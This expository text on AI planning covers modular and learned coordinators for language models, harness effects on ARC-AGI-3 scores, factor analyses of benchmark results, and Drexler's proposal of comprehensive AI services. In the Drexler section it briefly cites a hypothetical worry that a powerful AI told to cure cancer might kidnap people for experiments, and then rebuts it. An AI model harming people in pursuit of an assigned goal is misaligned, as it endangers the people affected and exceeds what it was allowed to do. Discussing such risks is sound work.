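In the experiments on games, researchers tried to make a language model itself a better planner. Other researchers leave the models as they are and add a coordinator, which divides a task into parts, assigns each part to a model or a tool, and combines the results. Cicero joined a planner to a language model for a single game, but these coordinators are meant to handle many kinds of task. They are the closest thing so far to an executive that one could add to existing skills.

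### An executive modelled on the frontal lobes

In 2023 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that language models often planned routes between rooms that no door connected, although the models could tell that such a route was impossible when asked about it separately. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad tried to supply coordination from outside the models in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023). The version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, starts from the premise that language models can often carry out the separate functions of planning but struggle to coordinate them towards a goal, a description that would also largely fit the patients with frontal lobe damage.

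Their Modular Agentic Planner, or MAP, divides planning among six modules that correspond loosely to parts of the prefrontal cortex. Each module is a copy of GPT-4 with its own instructions and, in most tasks, two or three worked examples. One test was a disguised version of the Towers of Hanoi. Three lists, A, B and C, hold the numbers 0, 1 and 2. A number can move only from the end of one list to the end of another, and only if it is larger than every number already there. Suppose all three numbers start in A, in order, and have to finish in C:

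1. The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal. The 0 has to reach C first, and 1 and 2 are in its way, so the subgoal is to have 0 in A, and 1 and 2 in B.
2. The Actor proposes two moves, 2 to B and 2 to C.
3. The Monitor checks them against the rules. If the Actor had proposed moving 1, the Monitor would have rejected the move, because 1 is not at the end of its list.
4. The Predictor works out what the lists would look like after each move. The Actor then proposes further moves from there, so the search looks two moves ahead.
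5. The Evaluator estimates how far each resulting position is from the subgoal, and the program makes the first move on the path to the nearest one.
6. The Orchestrator checks whether the lists match the subgoal. With the best play they do after three moves (2 to C, 1 to B, 2 to B), and MAP goes on to the final goal, which takes four more.

The fifth step can easily go wrong. GPT-4 wrote the formula for the estimate. For each number, the formula counts how many places the number is from its correct position in a list, and adds a penalty if the number is in the wrong list. Moving 2 to C and then 1 to B leaves the subgoal one move away. Moving 2 to B and then 1 to C leaves it three moves away. Yet the formula gives both positions the same estimate, whatever the size of the penalty, because each has one error of place and one number in the wrong list. An Evaluator that followed the formula exactly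 would leave the program to choose its first move at random.

These are the results for problems with three numbers:

| Set-up | Problems solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| Complete MAP | 74% | 0% |
| MAP without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| MAP without the search | 32% | 0% |
| MAP without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

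Part of MAP's lead came from a standard strategy for choosing subgoals, which the researchers had written into the TaskDecomposer's instructions. When they gave GPT-4 the same strategy and examples that spelled out the reasoning, it solved 50%. The modules account for the remaining lead of about 24 points, and they required about 43 calls to GPT-4 per problem. MAP also solved 50% when its modules ran on Llama 3 70B, a smaller model that solved at most 29% by itself.

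The Monitor made the largest difference. GPT-4 broke the rules when it had to solve a whole problem, but it could detect illegal moves when that was its only task. Search alone was not enough. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier harness that also searches but has no separate Monitor, solved only 6% of the problems. Mondal and colleagues examined one run in detail and found that the Monitor, Predictor and Orchestrator made no mistakes, so MAP was reliable at applying rules and predicting consequences. It was weak at proposing and judging moves. In all six failures, the Actor had at some point failed to propose a useful move and the Evaluator had failed to pick one.

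Despite its name, the Orchestrator only compares two sets of lists. Ordinary program code coordinates the modules by calling them in a fixed order. This code contains no subject knowledge, which makes MAP a good example of a small executive attached to skills that already existed. However, the researchers adjusted MAP for each kind of task. They left out the TaskDecomposer when the task was finding routes through rooms, the search when it was a benchmark of deliveries and disguised blocks, and the Evaluator and Orchestrator when it was answering questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. They also wrote new instructions for the modules each time. The researchers therefore did part of the integration themselves, by deciding which functions each task needed.

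MAP solved 27.4% of the disguised Blocksworld problems when it was given worked examples from that domain, but only 6.6% when the examples came from the Towers of Hanoi. GPT-4 alone solved none of them with the Towers of Hanoi examples, so some of MAP's benefit carried over to the new domain.

The premise also fits GPT-4 better than it fits later models. Without any modules, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the disguised planning tasks described earlier, so training can evidently produce much of this coordination within one model.

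### Small models that direct larger ones

In 2025 two research groups trained small language models to decide what parts a task has and which model or tool should handle each one, as MAP's designers had done by hand. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, starts from Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach it to direct web search, a code interpreter, models that specialise in mathematics or programming, and large general models such as GPT-5. The trained model, called Orchestrator, reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this up to 50 times.

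During training, Orchestrator makes several attempts at each task. A wrong answer earns no reward. A correct answer earns more if it was cheap and quick and used tools that the user prefers, with weights that depend on the user's instructions. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.5, some of the attempts fail, and the attempts cost between 10 and 50 cents. Correct answers that cost 10, 30 and 50 cents then earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. Training makes Orchestrator more likely to repeat the choices it made in attempts with above-average rewards. It thus learns which tools work and which are worth their price, under weights that it doesn't choose.

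Su and colleagues compared Orchestrator with other models on three tests. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many disciplines, FRAMES has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. All the models below could use search and a code interpreter. Costs and times are averages over the first two tests:

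| Coordinator | Could it call other models? | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | No | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

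Orchestrator scored slightly higher than GPT-5 did without other models, for less than a third of the cost. Most of its accuracy came from access to other models rather than from learning to coordinate them. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B rose from 4.7 to 30.6 on Humanity's Last Exam once it could call other models, mainly because it passed the work to GPT-5, which it called six times per task on average. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds. Orchestrator called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per task and used cheaper tools for the rest, so it mainly learned when it didn't need GPT-5.

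GPT-5 was far better than Qwen3-8B when neither could call other models, but it was the worse coordinator. This looks like a dissociation between competence and coordination. GPT-5 gave most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family, which Su and colleagues attribute to a bias towards related models. The prompt may also explain it. In a pilot study with the same prompt template, they had told the models to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 did cut its costs by about 40%, so it may have given too much weight to cost.

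Sakana AI, a Japanese company, built two coordinators. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes its whole plan before any work begins. The plan has up to five steps, and each step specifies a subtask in words, the model that should do it, and which earlier results to give that model. For one programming problem, Conductor assigned one model to devise an algorithm and a second to turn it into code.

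Conductor's training used only 960 problems. A plan that the software could not read earned 0, a readable plan that led to a wrong answer earned 0.5, and one that led to a correct answer earned 1. Early in training, Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but did not ask any model to check another's work. By the end it used planners and checkers, although nobody had rewarded it for that directly. The models it could call included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4:

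| Test | GPT-5 alone | Best single model | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 82.9 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 90.8 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| Average of all seven tests | 74.8 | 75.8 | 77.3 |

Someone who knew which model was best at each test and always used it would average 75.8, which would account for about two fifths of Conductor's lead over GPT-5. The remaining 1.5 points must come from choosing well among models question by question or from combining their work. Extra attempts alone probably don't explain those points, because Conductor also beat single models that revised their own answers up to five times.

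In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to make the coordinator as small as possible. They added a tiny network to a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The network reads the model's internal numbers and, on each of up to five turns, picks one of seven models and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans or criticises, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier either accepts the answer, which ends the process, or asks for a revision. The researchers adjusted fewer than 20,000 numbers in all, using an evolutionary method. Each round tests about 32 slightly different versions of the coordinator 16 times each, then averages the more successful ones to get the starting point for the next round.

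Trinity scored 86.2% on a set of LiveCodeBench problems, a record at the time. It also beat each of its seven models on four tests that were not used in its training. On three of the four tests it trained for, its score was close to the share of questions that at least one of the models answered correctly. So Trinity may owe its success more to choosing the right model for each question than to combining the models' skills.

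### Whether the coordinators are narrow

A system that coordinated many skills well without broad knowledge would be strong evidence for a separate executive. Trinity seems to come close, since its trained part is smaller than many chess evaluation functions were in bytes of code, and its designers discard every word that its small language model writes. But the trained part works from that model's internal numbers, which already reflect what a question is about and come from 0.6 billion parameters trained on a large and varied body of text. Orchestrator and Conductor also began as general language models. Such models contain a little knowledge about nearly everything, which is roughly what Armstrong's critics thought an executive would need.

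Trinity also leaves much of the executive's work to other models. When a task has to be divided into subgoals, the coordinator picks a model such as GPT-5 to act as the thinker, and that model divides the task. The thinker can even specify which role should come next. The coordinator itself learned something closer to dispatching than to planning. Conductor does more of the executive's work, because it writes the subtasks itself.

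The systems they direct are not narrow either. Several of the models could do the whole task alone, and the untrained Qwen3-8B scored very low on Humanity's Last Exam when it had only search and a code interpreter. The trained Orchestrator may get good results at a low price by calling on more capable models, but that doesn't show that it could coordinate narrow programs like the chess club's four. Su and colleagues report no test in which it had only narrow tools, which would be more relevant here than any of their comparisons.

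The researchers tested whether Orchestrator could use unfamiliar tools. They kept search and the code interpreter but replaced the language models with a set almost entirely new to it, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o. Orchestrator still came first on all three tests, scoring 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the next best coordinator scored 17.8. But its score on that test was down from 37.1 with the original set, and its score on τ²-Bench fell from 80.2 to 48.8. The other coordinators also scored lower, and the new set did not include GPT-5, so much of the decline may reflect weaker tools.

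Orchestrator could handle new models partly because the available tools and their prices varied during its training. It also received a description of each model's strengths and weaknesses. Another language model wrote these descriptions after seeing how each model did on ten tasks. One describes a model as strong in biology but unreliable with the exact names of chemicals. To use such a description, a coordinator has to know what chemistry is and recognise when a question involves it, so Orchestrator's ability to work with new models depends on its broad knowledge.

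Conductor's flexibility is more limited. Nielsen and colleagues trained it further with only a random selection of its usual models available for each question. This prepares it to work when some of those models are missing, but not to use new ones.

### Two harnesses for the same games

A harness may also look like an added executive when it is something simpler. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try out actions, work out the rules, infer the goal and then reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who completed the same level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the organisation that runs the test, gives Astra's results on games that are not public:

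| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It shows the model the game and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, from one request to the next. It also shortens Astra's long conversations so that the model can continue to use earlier work.

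OpenAI had examined the effect of such differences on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

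OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their official scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. A full run at maximum effort also cost less in the Provider Adapter, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

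In the Standard column, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% at low effort. OpenAI's explanation might account for this odd result. A model that reasons privately loses that reasoning after each action, while a model that doesn't may put more of what it has worked out into its notes, so a little private reasoning could be worse than none. This is a guess, and the published scores don't confirm it.

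Some news reports, including The Next Web's, made the improvement over earlier models look larger than it was by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. The only score for Sol with its reasoning preserved is 38.3%, from OpenAI's own test on the public games. In the Standard harness, Sol scored higher on those games than on the private ones, so its score on the private games with reasoning preserved would probably be lower than 38.3%.

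### An added executive or a released one

Since the model and the games were the same, the gap between Astra's two scores must come from the harness. One could conclude that the Provider Adapter supplied an executive that Astra lacked. Part of an executive's job is to keep hold of a plan over time, and the patients Shallice and Burgess studied seemed to have lost that ability. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on similar grounds. That harness leaves the model to decide what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. By this standard, Astra's missing 37 points reflect a real weakness in choosing what to remember.

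The evidence better supports the view that the harness let Astra use an ability it already had. MAP's code made GPT-4 set a subgoal, check its moves and look ahead. The Provider Adapter only returns to Astra what Astra has already worked out, so Astra has to do the exploring and planning. Sol, a weaker model, reached only 38.3% with much the same help, less than Astra scored without it. If the harness did the planning, Sol should have played well too. The Standard harness is a useful common test for models from different companies, but it makes them play without remembering their earlier thoughts, a handicap that the people who set the human baseline didn't have.

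Memory alone is not enough for planning, and the next section describes a scratchpad that failed to improve it. Astra's notes seem to have been useful. They recorded the rules of each game in a shorthand it invented as it played, along with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to two mechanisms in order. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. These results are unusually good for portability because nobody gave Astra a world model, a list of useful subgoals or even the aim of the game. ARC Prize notes that the games are still much simpler than the real world. Their rules never involve chance, and every game has a definite goal.

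A third harness, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for fighting and another to predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. In other games it wrote search algorithms and planners. In this respect Astra resembles the "general intelligence module" that Armstrong's commenter imagined, which would produce specialised modules as needed. The planners were separate programs, each probably useless outside its own game, and Astra's broad ability was working out what kind of planner each game needed.

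## Whether test scores of AI models show one general ability or several

Engineers can run a coordinator like MAP without one of its modules. They cannot do the same with a general language model, because nobody knows which parts of the network do the planning. Researchers can instead compare the scores of many models on many tests. If planning is largely independent of other skills, some models should plan well but do badly at the rest, and others should do the reverse. If it comes with broad competence, the same models should do best at everything.

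### From correlations to a general factor

The usual method for such comparisons is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. Suppose five models take three tests and get these made-up scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 60 |

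Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The correlation between mathematics and programming scores is 0.80, and each correlates with history scores at 0.74.

Factor analysis tries to explain these correlations by giving each model a single number, its factor score. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely its results follow the factor score. Everything else that affects the results counts as particular to that test. On these assumptions, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

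- mathematics loading × programming loading = 0.80
- mathematics loading × history loading = 0.74
- programming loading × history loading = 0.74

The loadings are 0.89 for mathematics and programming and 0.83 for history. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, here 80%, 80% and 68%. On average, one general factor accounts for 76% of the variation in the table. Three loadings can usually match three correlations, so this example does not test whether one factor is enough. With ten tests, ten loadings have to match 45 correlations. A single factor may then fit badly, in which case researchers add a second or a third.

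A factor is a pattern across systems and need not correspond to a part inside any of them. Suppose someone grades a hundred chess clubs on their arbiters, accounts and coffee. Rich clubs will tend to do well on all three, so the grades will have a general factor, but it won't correspond to any one member of a club. Thomson similarly argued that many separate abilities could produce a general factor in people.

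If all five models in the table used the same excellent planner, factor analysis could not detect it, because the method uses only the differences between models.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) separate the claim that a model performs well across many tasks from the claim, often confused with it, that the model does so because of an internal property called intelligence. They argue that researchers can measure the first without assuming the second, and that an evaluation needs only the first. That seems right for someone choosing a model. But someone who wants to build a planner separately needs to know what produces the performance, and a measure of breadth doesn't provide that.

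### Three factors, then one

Ryan Burnell and colleagues made the first such study of language models in 2023, using the scores of 29 models on a collection of tests called HELM. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, based on the tests with high loadings on each. These names are interpretations. The reasoning factor, for example, covered mathematics problems but also BBQ, a test designed to detect social bias. Kearns (2025) reviews this study and later work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

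Comprehension also correlated with the other two factors, at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The statistical fit fell short of the usual standards, as the researchers had expected with so few AI models.

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the test scores of 591 AI models. They first tried to group the tests using categories from research on human abilities, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but could not get these categories to fit the scores. A general factor with high loadings on every test fitted much better and accounted for 66% of the variation. A second factor combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

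*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports an even stronger general factor. It analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used tests, including science questions, competition mathematics, programming and customer service. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The tests' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77, for Humanity's Last Exam, to 0.94, for graduate-level science questions.

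One might conclude that the models have a single general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that popular tests largely repeat one another. They therefore adapted three tests from neuropsychology:

- In Raven's matrices, the model has to work out the missing cell of a three-by-three grid of patterns.
- In a test of spatial working memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that cannot contain one.
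- The third is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Roca and colleagues gave to frontal patients.

The researchers gave these tests to ten models. On the versions in words, the best models matched or beat small groups of human volunteers. Many models did much worse when the same kind of problem was shown as a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on the harder box search with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words. Its difficulty was therefore mainly with the picture rather than the search.

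The average score on the three tests correlated 0.86 with the average on standard tests, so the new tests mostly ranked the models in the same order. The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49% of these puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28%. These puzzles seem to test an ability outside the general factor, but with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

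Epoch AI also found one main dimension when it analysed a broad set of test scores in 2025. It called a second, smaller dimension "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at long tasks with tools and relatively weak at mathematics and images. Long tasks with tools require integration, so this pattern could mean that integration is partly separate from other skills. It could also reflect what Anthropic chose to train its models for.

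### Larger models improve at everything together

Large models usually beat small ones on nearly every test. A sample that contains both will therefore have a general factor even if the skills have nothing else in common. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of model size. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the tests would be

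(0.80 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28.

Most of the apparent connection between the two skills would then come from model size. This is a real concern because Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Kearns tried to account for the size of AI models by including it in a statistical analysis of their test scores. The analysis covered 4,395 open models and 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. It assumed that each ability depends partly on size and partly on other things, and that each task has its own errors. This approach fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, according to measures that penalise complexity. It also removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size.

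However, adjusting for a network's size may also remove the general ability the researcher wants to measure, if larger networks are better at everything because they have more of that ability. Neuropsychologists had the same problem when they controlled for fluid intelligence in patients with frontal lobe damage.

The adjustment may also remove too little. Size explained only about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, but parameter count is a poor measure of the effort put into a model. A small recent model with better training data can beat a large old one at most tasks, and a general factor could reflect that advantage too.

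The choice of models can also affect which factors appear. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and discarded most, largely because they were near-copies of others. Companies may also release only the models that do well in their own tests. A factor therefore describes the models that people decided to build and publish.

The general factor is still useful for prediction. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on seven tests to three dimensions, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. They used these dimensions to forecast how stronger models would do on other, more complex tasks, and did so more accurately than forecasts based on size or computing power alone. But a dimension can predict scores without causing them.

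### Two abilities within planning

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities within planning itself. They used 1,040 questions about classical planning problems, 130 of each of eight kinds. In the earlier problem where block C sits on block A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, the questions might be:

| Kind | Example | Ability it mainly tests |
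|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which moves are possible now? | Operational reasoning |
| Progression | What changes if C goes to the table? | Operational reasoning |
| Validation | Which step of this plan is the first to fail? | Operational reasoning |
| Next action | Which move brings the goal closer? | Some of each |
| Justification | Which steps of this plan are unnecessary? | Little of either |
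| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | Structural enumeration |
| Action reachability | Which move can never become possible? | Structural enumeration |
| Landmarks | What must become true in every successful plan? | Structural enumeration |

The researchers chose the names in the last column after the analysis. Operational reasoning concerns what is possible now and what each action changes, while structural enumeration concerns all the situations that could ever arise. One question about transport asked for an action that could never become possible. The right answer was to unload an airplane at a place without an airport, but the model named a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. Its notes included a reminder to check which other places had airports, but it answered without checking.

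The researchers tested models from three families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered in up to three ways: directly, after writing out its reasoning in steps (chain of thought), and in a scratchpad harness. The harness required the model to keep files listing situations still to explore, situations already checked, dead ends and possible answers.

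Huang and colleagues analysed the results with item response theory, which estimates the ability of each respondent and the difficulty of each question together. A respondent here is one model answering in one of the three ways. If θ is its ability and b is the difficulty of the question, the simplest version gives

probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. With an ability 3 points above the difficulty, it is right 95% of the time, and with an ability 3 points below, 5%. The researchers compared this with two ways of using two abilities:

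- **Added:** σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d), where d is the difficulty of the question.
- **Multiplied:** σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where each question has a difficulty for each ability.

Suppose a respondent has abilities of 3 and −3 and all the difficulties are zero. The version that adds abilities predicts success half the time, because the strength makes up for the weakness. The version that multiplies probabilities predicts 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%, because the question requires both abilities.

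To compare the versions, the researchers withheld some of the answers, fitted each version to the rest and checked how well it predicted the withheld ones:

| Version | Withheld answers predicted correctly | Prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 84.7% | 0.357 |
| Two abilities, added | 84.7% | 0.353 |
| Two abilities, multiplied | 86.1% | 0.325 |
| Four abilities, multiplied | 86.3% | 0.319 |

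Huang and colleagues chose two multiplied abilities because a third and fourth improved the predictions very little. They concluded that planning requires two abilities and that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. They then estimated how each ability changed with size and with the way of answering:

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
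| Chain-of-thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Seven of the eight models that could use the scratchpad properly were no more accurate overall with it than with chain-of-thought. The largest Qwen3.5 model got 48% of the questions right when answering directly, 62% with chain-of-thought and 54% with the scratchpad. Keeping the files may have made the task harder for models of this size, a problem that Astra's Provider Adapter harness avoided.

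### Whether there are really two

One step in the argument for two abilities fails. As the paper writes the added version, θ₁ and θ₂ appear only as a sum, so a single ability equal to that sum would give exactly the same predictions. For example, a respondent with abilities of 3 and −3 gets the same predictions as one with 1 and −1. The added version therefore could not have done appreciably better than the one-ability version, whether or not planning abilities can make up for each other.

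A fair test would let the weight of the two abilities vary from question to question. A landmark question could depend mostly on the second ability and a progression question mostly on the first, while strength in one could still make up for weakness in the other. The paper's comparison doesn't include such a test.

The multiplied version predicted withheld answers better than a single ability, which is decent evidence that one number per respondent is not enough. Huang and colleagues also cite BIC, a score that penalises each extra parameter by the logarithm of the number of observations, but this argument is weaker. Their published values correspond to nine observations, the number of models in the original analysis. But each model answered in three ways, which makes 27 respondents. With 27 observations, BIC would favour a single ability, with a score of about 22,700 against 23,800 for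 the multiplied version (lower is better). One could defend using nine, because three sets of answers from one model are not independent, but then the whole analysis has a sample of only nine.

The finding that structural enumeration barely improves with size also needs care, because it describes an estimated ability, not the share of questions answered correctly. With chain-of-thought, the models averaged 29% on both reachability and landmark questions, while the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 57% and 54%. Larger models may well be much better at these questions. In the multiplied version, every question requires both abilities, so this improvement can appear as better operational reasoning instead of better structural enumeration. The models averaged only 3% on action reachability, and it is hard to tell from scores that close to zero which model is better.

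Huang and colleagues base their interpretation of the second ability partly on a comparison of question formats. On action reachability, accuracy rose to 63% when the models only had to answer yes or no, which suggested that they could recognise an answer but not find one. But guessing alone would give 50%, so a model that knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score 63%.

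Stronger models may also have overcome the weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more competition planning tasks than the best classical planner in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, which seems to require some grasp of what is reachable. But it may still be unable to answer direct questions about reachability, since a planner can find a way to the goal without listing everything that is impossible.

Research on logical proofs suggests a different division. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models, using a program that ignores small slips and finds the first serious error in a proof. The strongest models often had a good strategy but made mistakes in carrying it out. Models also wrote steps that they correctly rejected when shown them in isolation. Handling single steps was therefore often the weak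 point, whereas in Huang and colleagues' analysis it was the ability that improved. The contrast is incomplete, because no model could complete the hardest proofs, including those that required reasoning about many combinations at once. Still, it is a reason to doubt that planning divides in the same way for all tasks.

### Comparing models and changing one

Nearly all the systems in these studies are general language models that learned from similar text, so they are the wrong sample for deciding whether one ability can exist without the others. If the five models in the first table took a chess test and each got the same score as in mathematics, the correlation between chess and mathematics would be 1. Adding Stockfish, with 100 in chess and 0 in mathematics, would lower the correlation to −0.02. Both figures are correct for their samples, but neither determines whether an engineer could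 connect Stockfish to one of the models.

To find that out, researchers have to change a system and measure the result, as DeepMind did when it removed the search from AlphaGo Zero. Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment of this kind. They used a classical planner to work out which facts or actions were reachable in each problem and gave the complete list to the largest Qwen3.5 model. In another condition, the model had to write its own program to produce the list. In a third, it analysed its failures and tried again. These are the shares of correct answers:

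| Questions | Chain-of-thought | List from the planner | Own program | Analysing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% | 65.4% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The researchers conclude that the model can use a list of possibilities but cannot produce one. This conclusion fits the results on the reachability questions, where the planner's list helped and the model's own programs usually described the problem wrongly, but not those on the landmark questions, where the list made no real difference and analysing failures helped most.

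The reachability result is still a small example of attachability, because a separate planner made up for a weakness in the language model. But when the researchers supplied only part of the list, the model's accuracy on reachability fell to 37%, well below its accuracy without any list. The planner, which needs an exact description of each problem, could also have answered nearly all the reachability questions without the language model.

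## Drexler's proposal to build general capability from specialised services

The planner that gave a language model a list of reachable facts helped it with one kind of question. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed that specialised programs could help one another in many such ways until together they could do any task. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. The proposal resembles Minsky's society of simple agents, but on the scale of an economy, and Drexler mentioned in an earlier talk with the same title (Drexler, 2018) that Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee.

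In Drexler's proposal, a service is a task that a system performs for someone using limited time and resources. Some services are narrow, such as recognising faces, and others are broad, such as translating any text. No single system has to be generally intelligent. The collection as a whole is general because one of its services is developing new services, which lets it take on new tasks. The proposal includes agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by planning and acting in the world, such as self-driving cars. But the collection produces these agents, and no single agent runs the rest of it.

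The proposal relies on a distinction between learning and competence. Drexler observed that people call a child intelligent because she can learn, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. The expert could still solve them if he stopped being able to learn. Similarly, a company can train a translation program once and then run copies that learn nothing more. A program can therefore do a job well without containing the system that trained it.

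### A footbridge designed by services

The 2019 report sketches how services might share the work of engineering design. Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a river:

1. A conversational service turns the council's wishes and sketches into an informal description.
2. A second service turns the description into a specification, with a span, a load and a maximum cost. If the requirements conflict, it goes back to the council with questions.
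3. Design services propose bridges, simulate them, score them against the specification and try again.
4. A library stores useful designs so that later projects can start from them.
5. Other services look for faults in the best designs and compare them with rival proposals, and the council chooses one.
6. After construction, reports on how the bridge performs go to the services that develop design services.

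Only the third step is a search. The engineers who designed the system chose the order of the steps, as in MAP. Drexler argues that a single all-purpose machine would have to do the same work, but where nobody could see it. That is a good reason not to assume that one large system is simpler, but it doesn't show that the parts would work as well if engineers built them separately.

Drexler treats biomedical research the same way. Some researchers had worried that a very capable machine told to cure cancer might kidnap people for experiments. He replies that nobody needs to assign such a broad goal to one machine. Separate services could develop techniques, model cells, run experiments and review funding proposals, while doctors, patients and regulators would still have a say.

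Each task also has to reach a service that can do it. The report suggests describing tasks and services by lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. Imagine just two numbers, one for language and one for engineering, and a request to translate a building standard, placed at (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives its similarity to each service:

| Service | Position | Similarity to the request |
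|---|---|---|
| General translator | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Bridge simulator | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Technical translator | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |

The request goes to the technical translator. If no service is close enough, a request goes instead to a slower service that trains a new one. Real systems use up to thousands of numbers, and the online retailer Alibaba already recommended products this way on a scale of billions.

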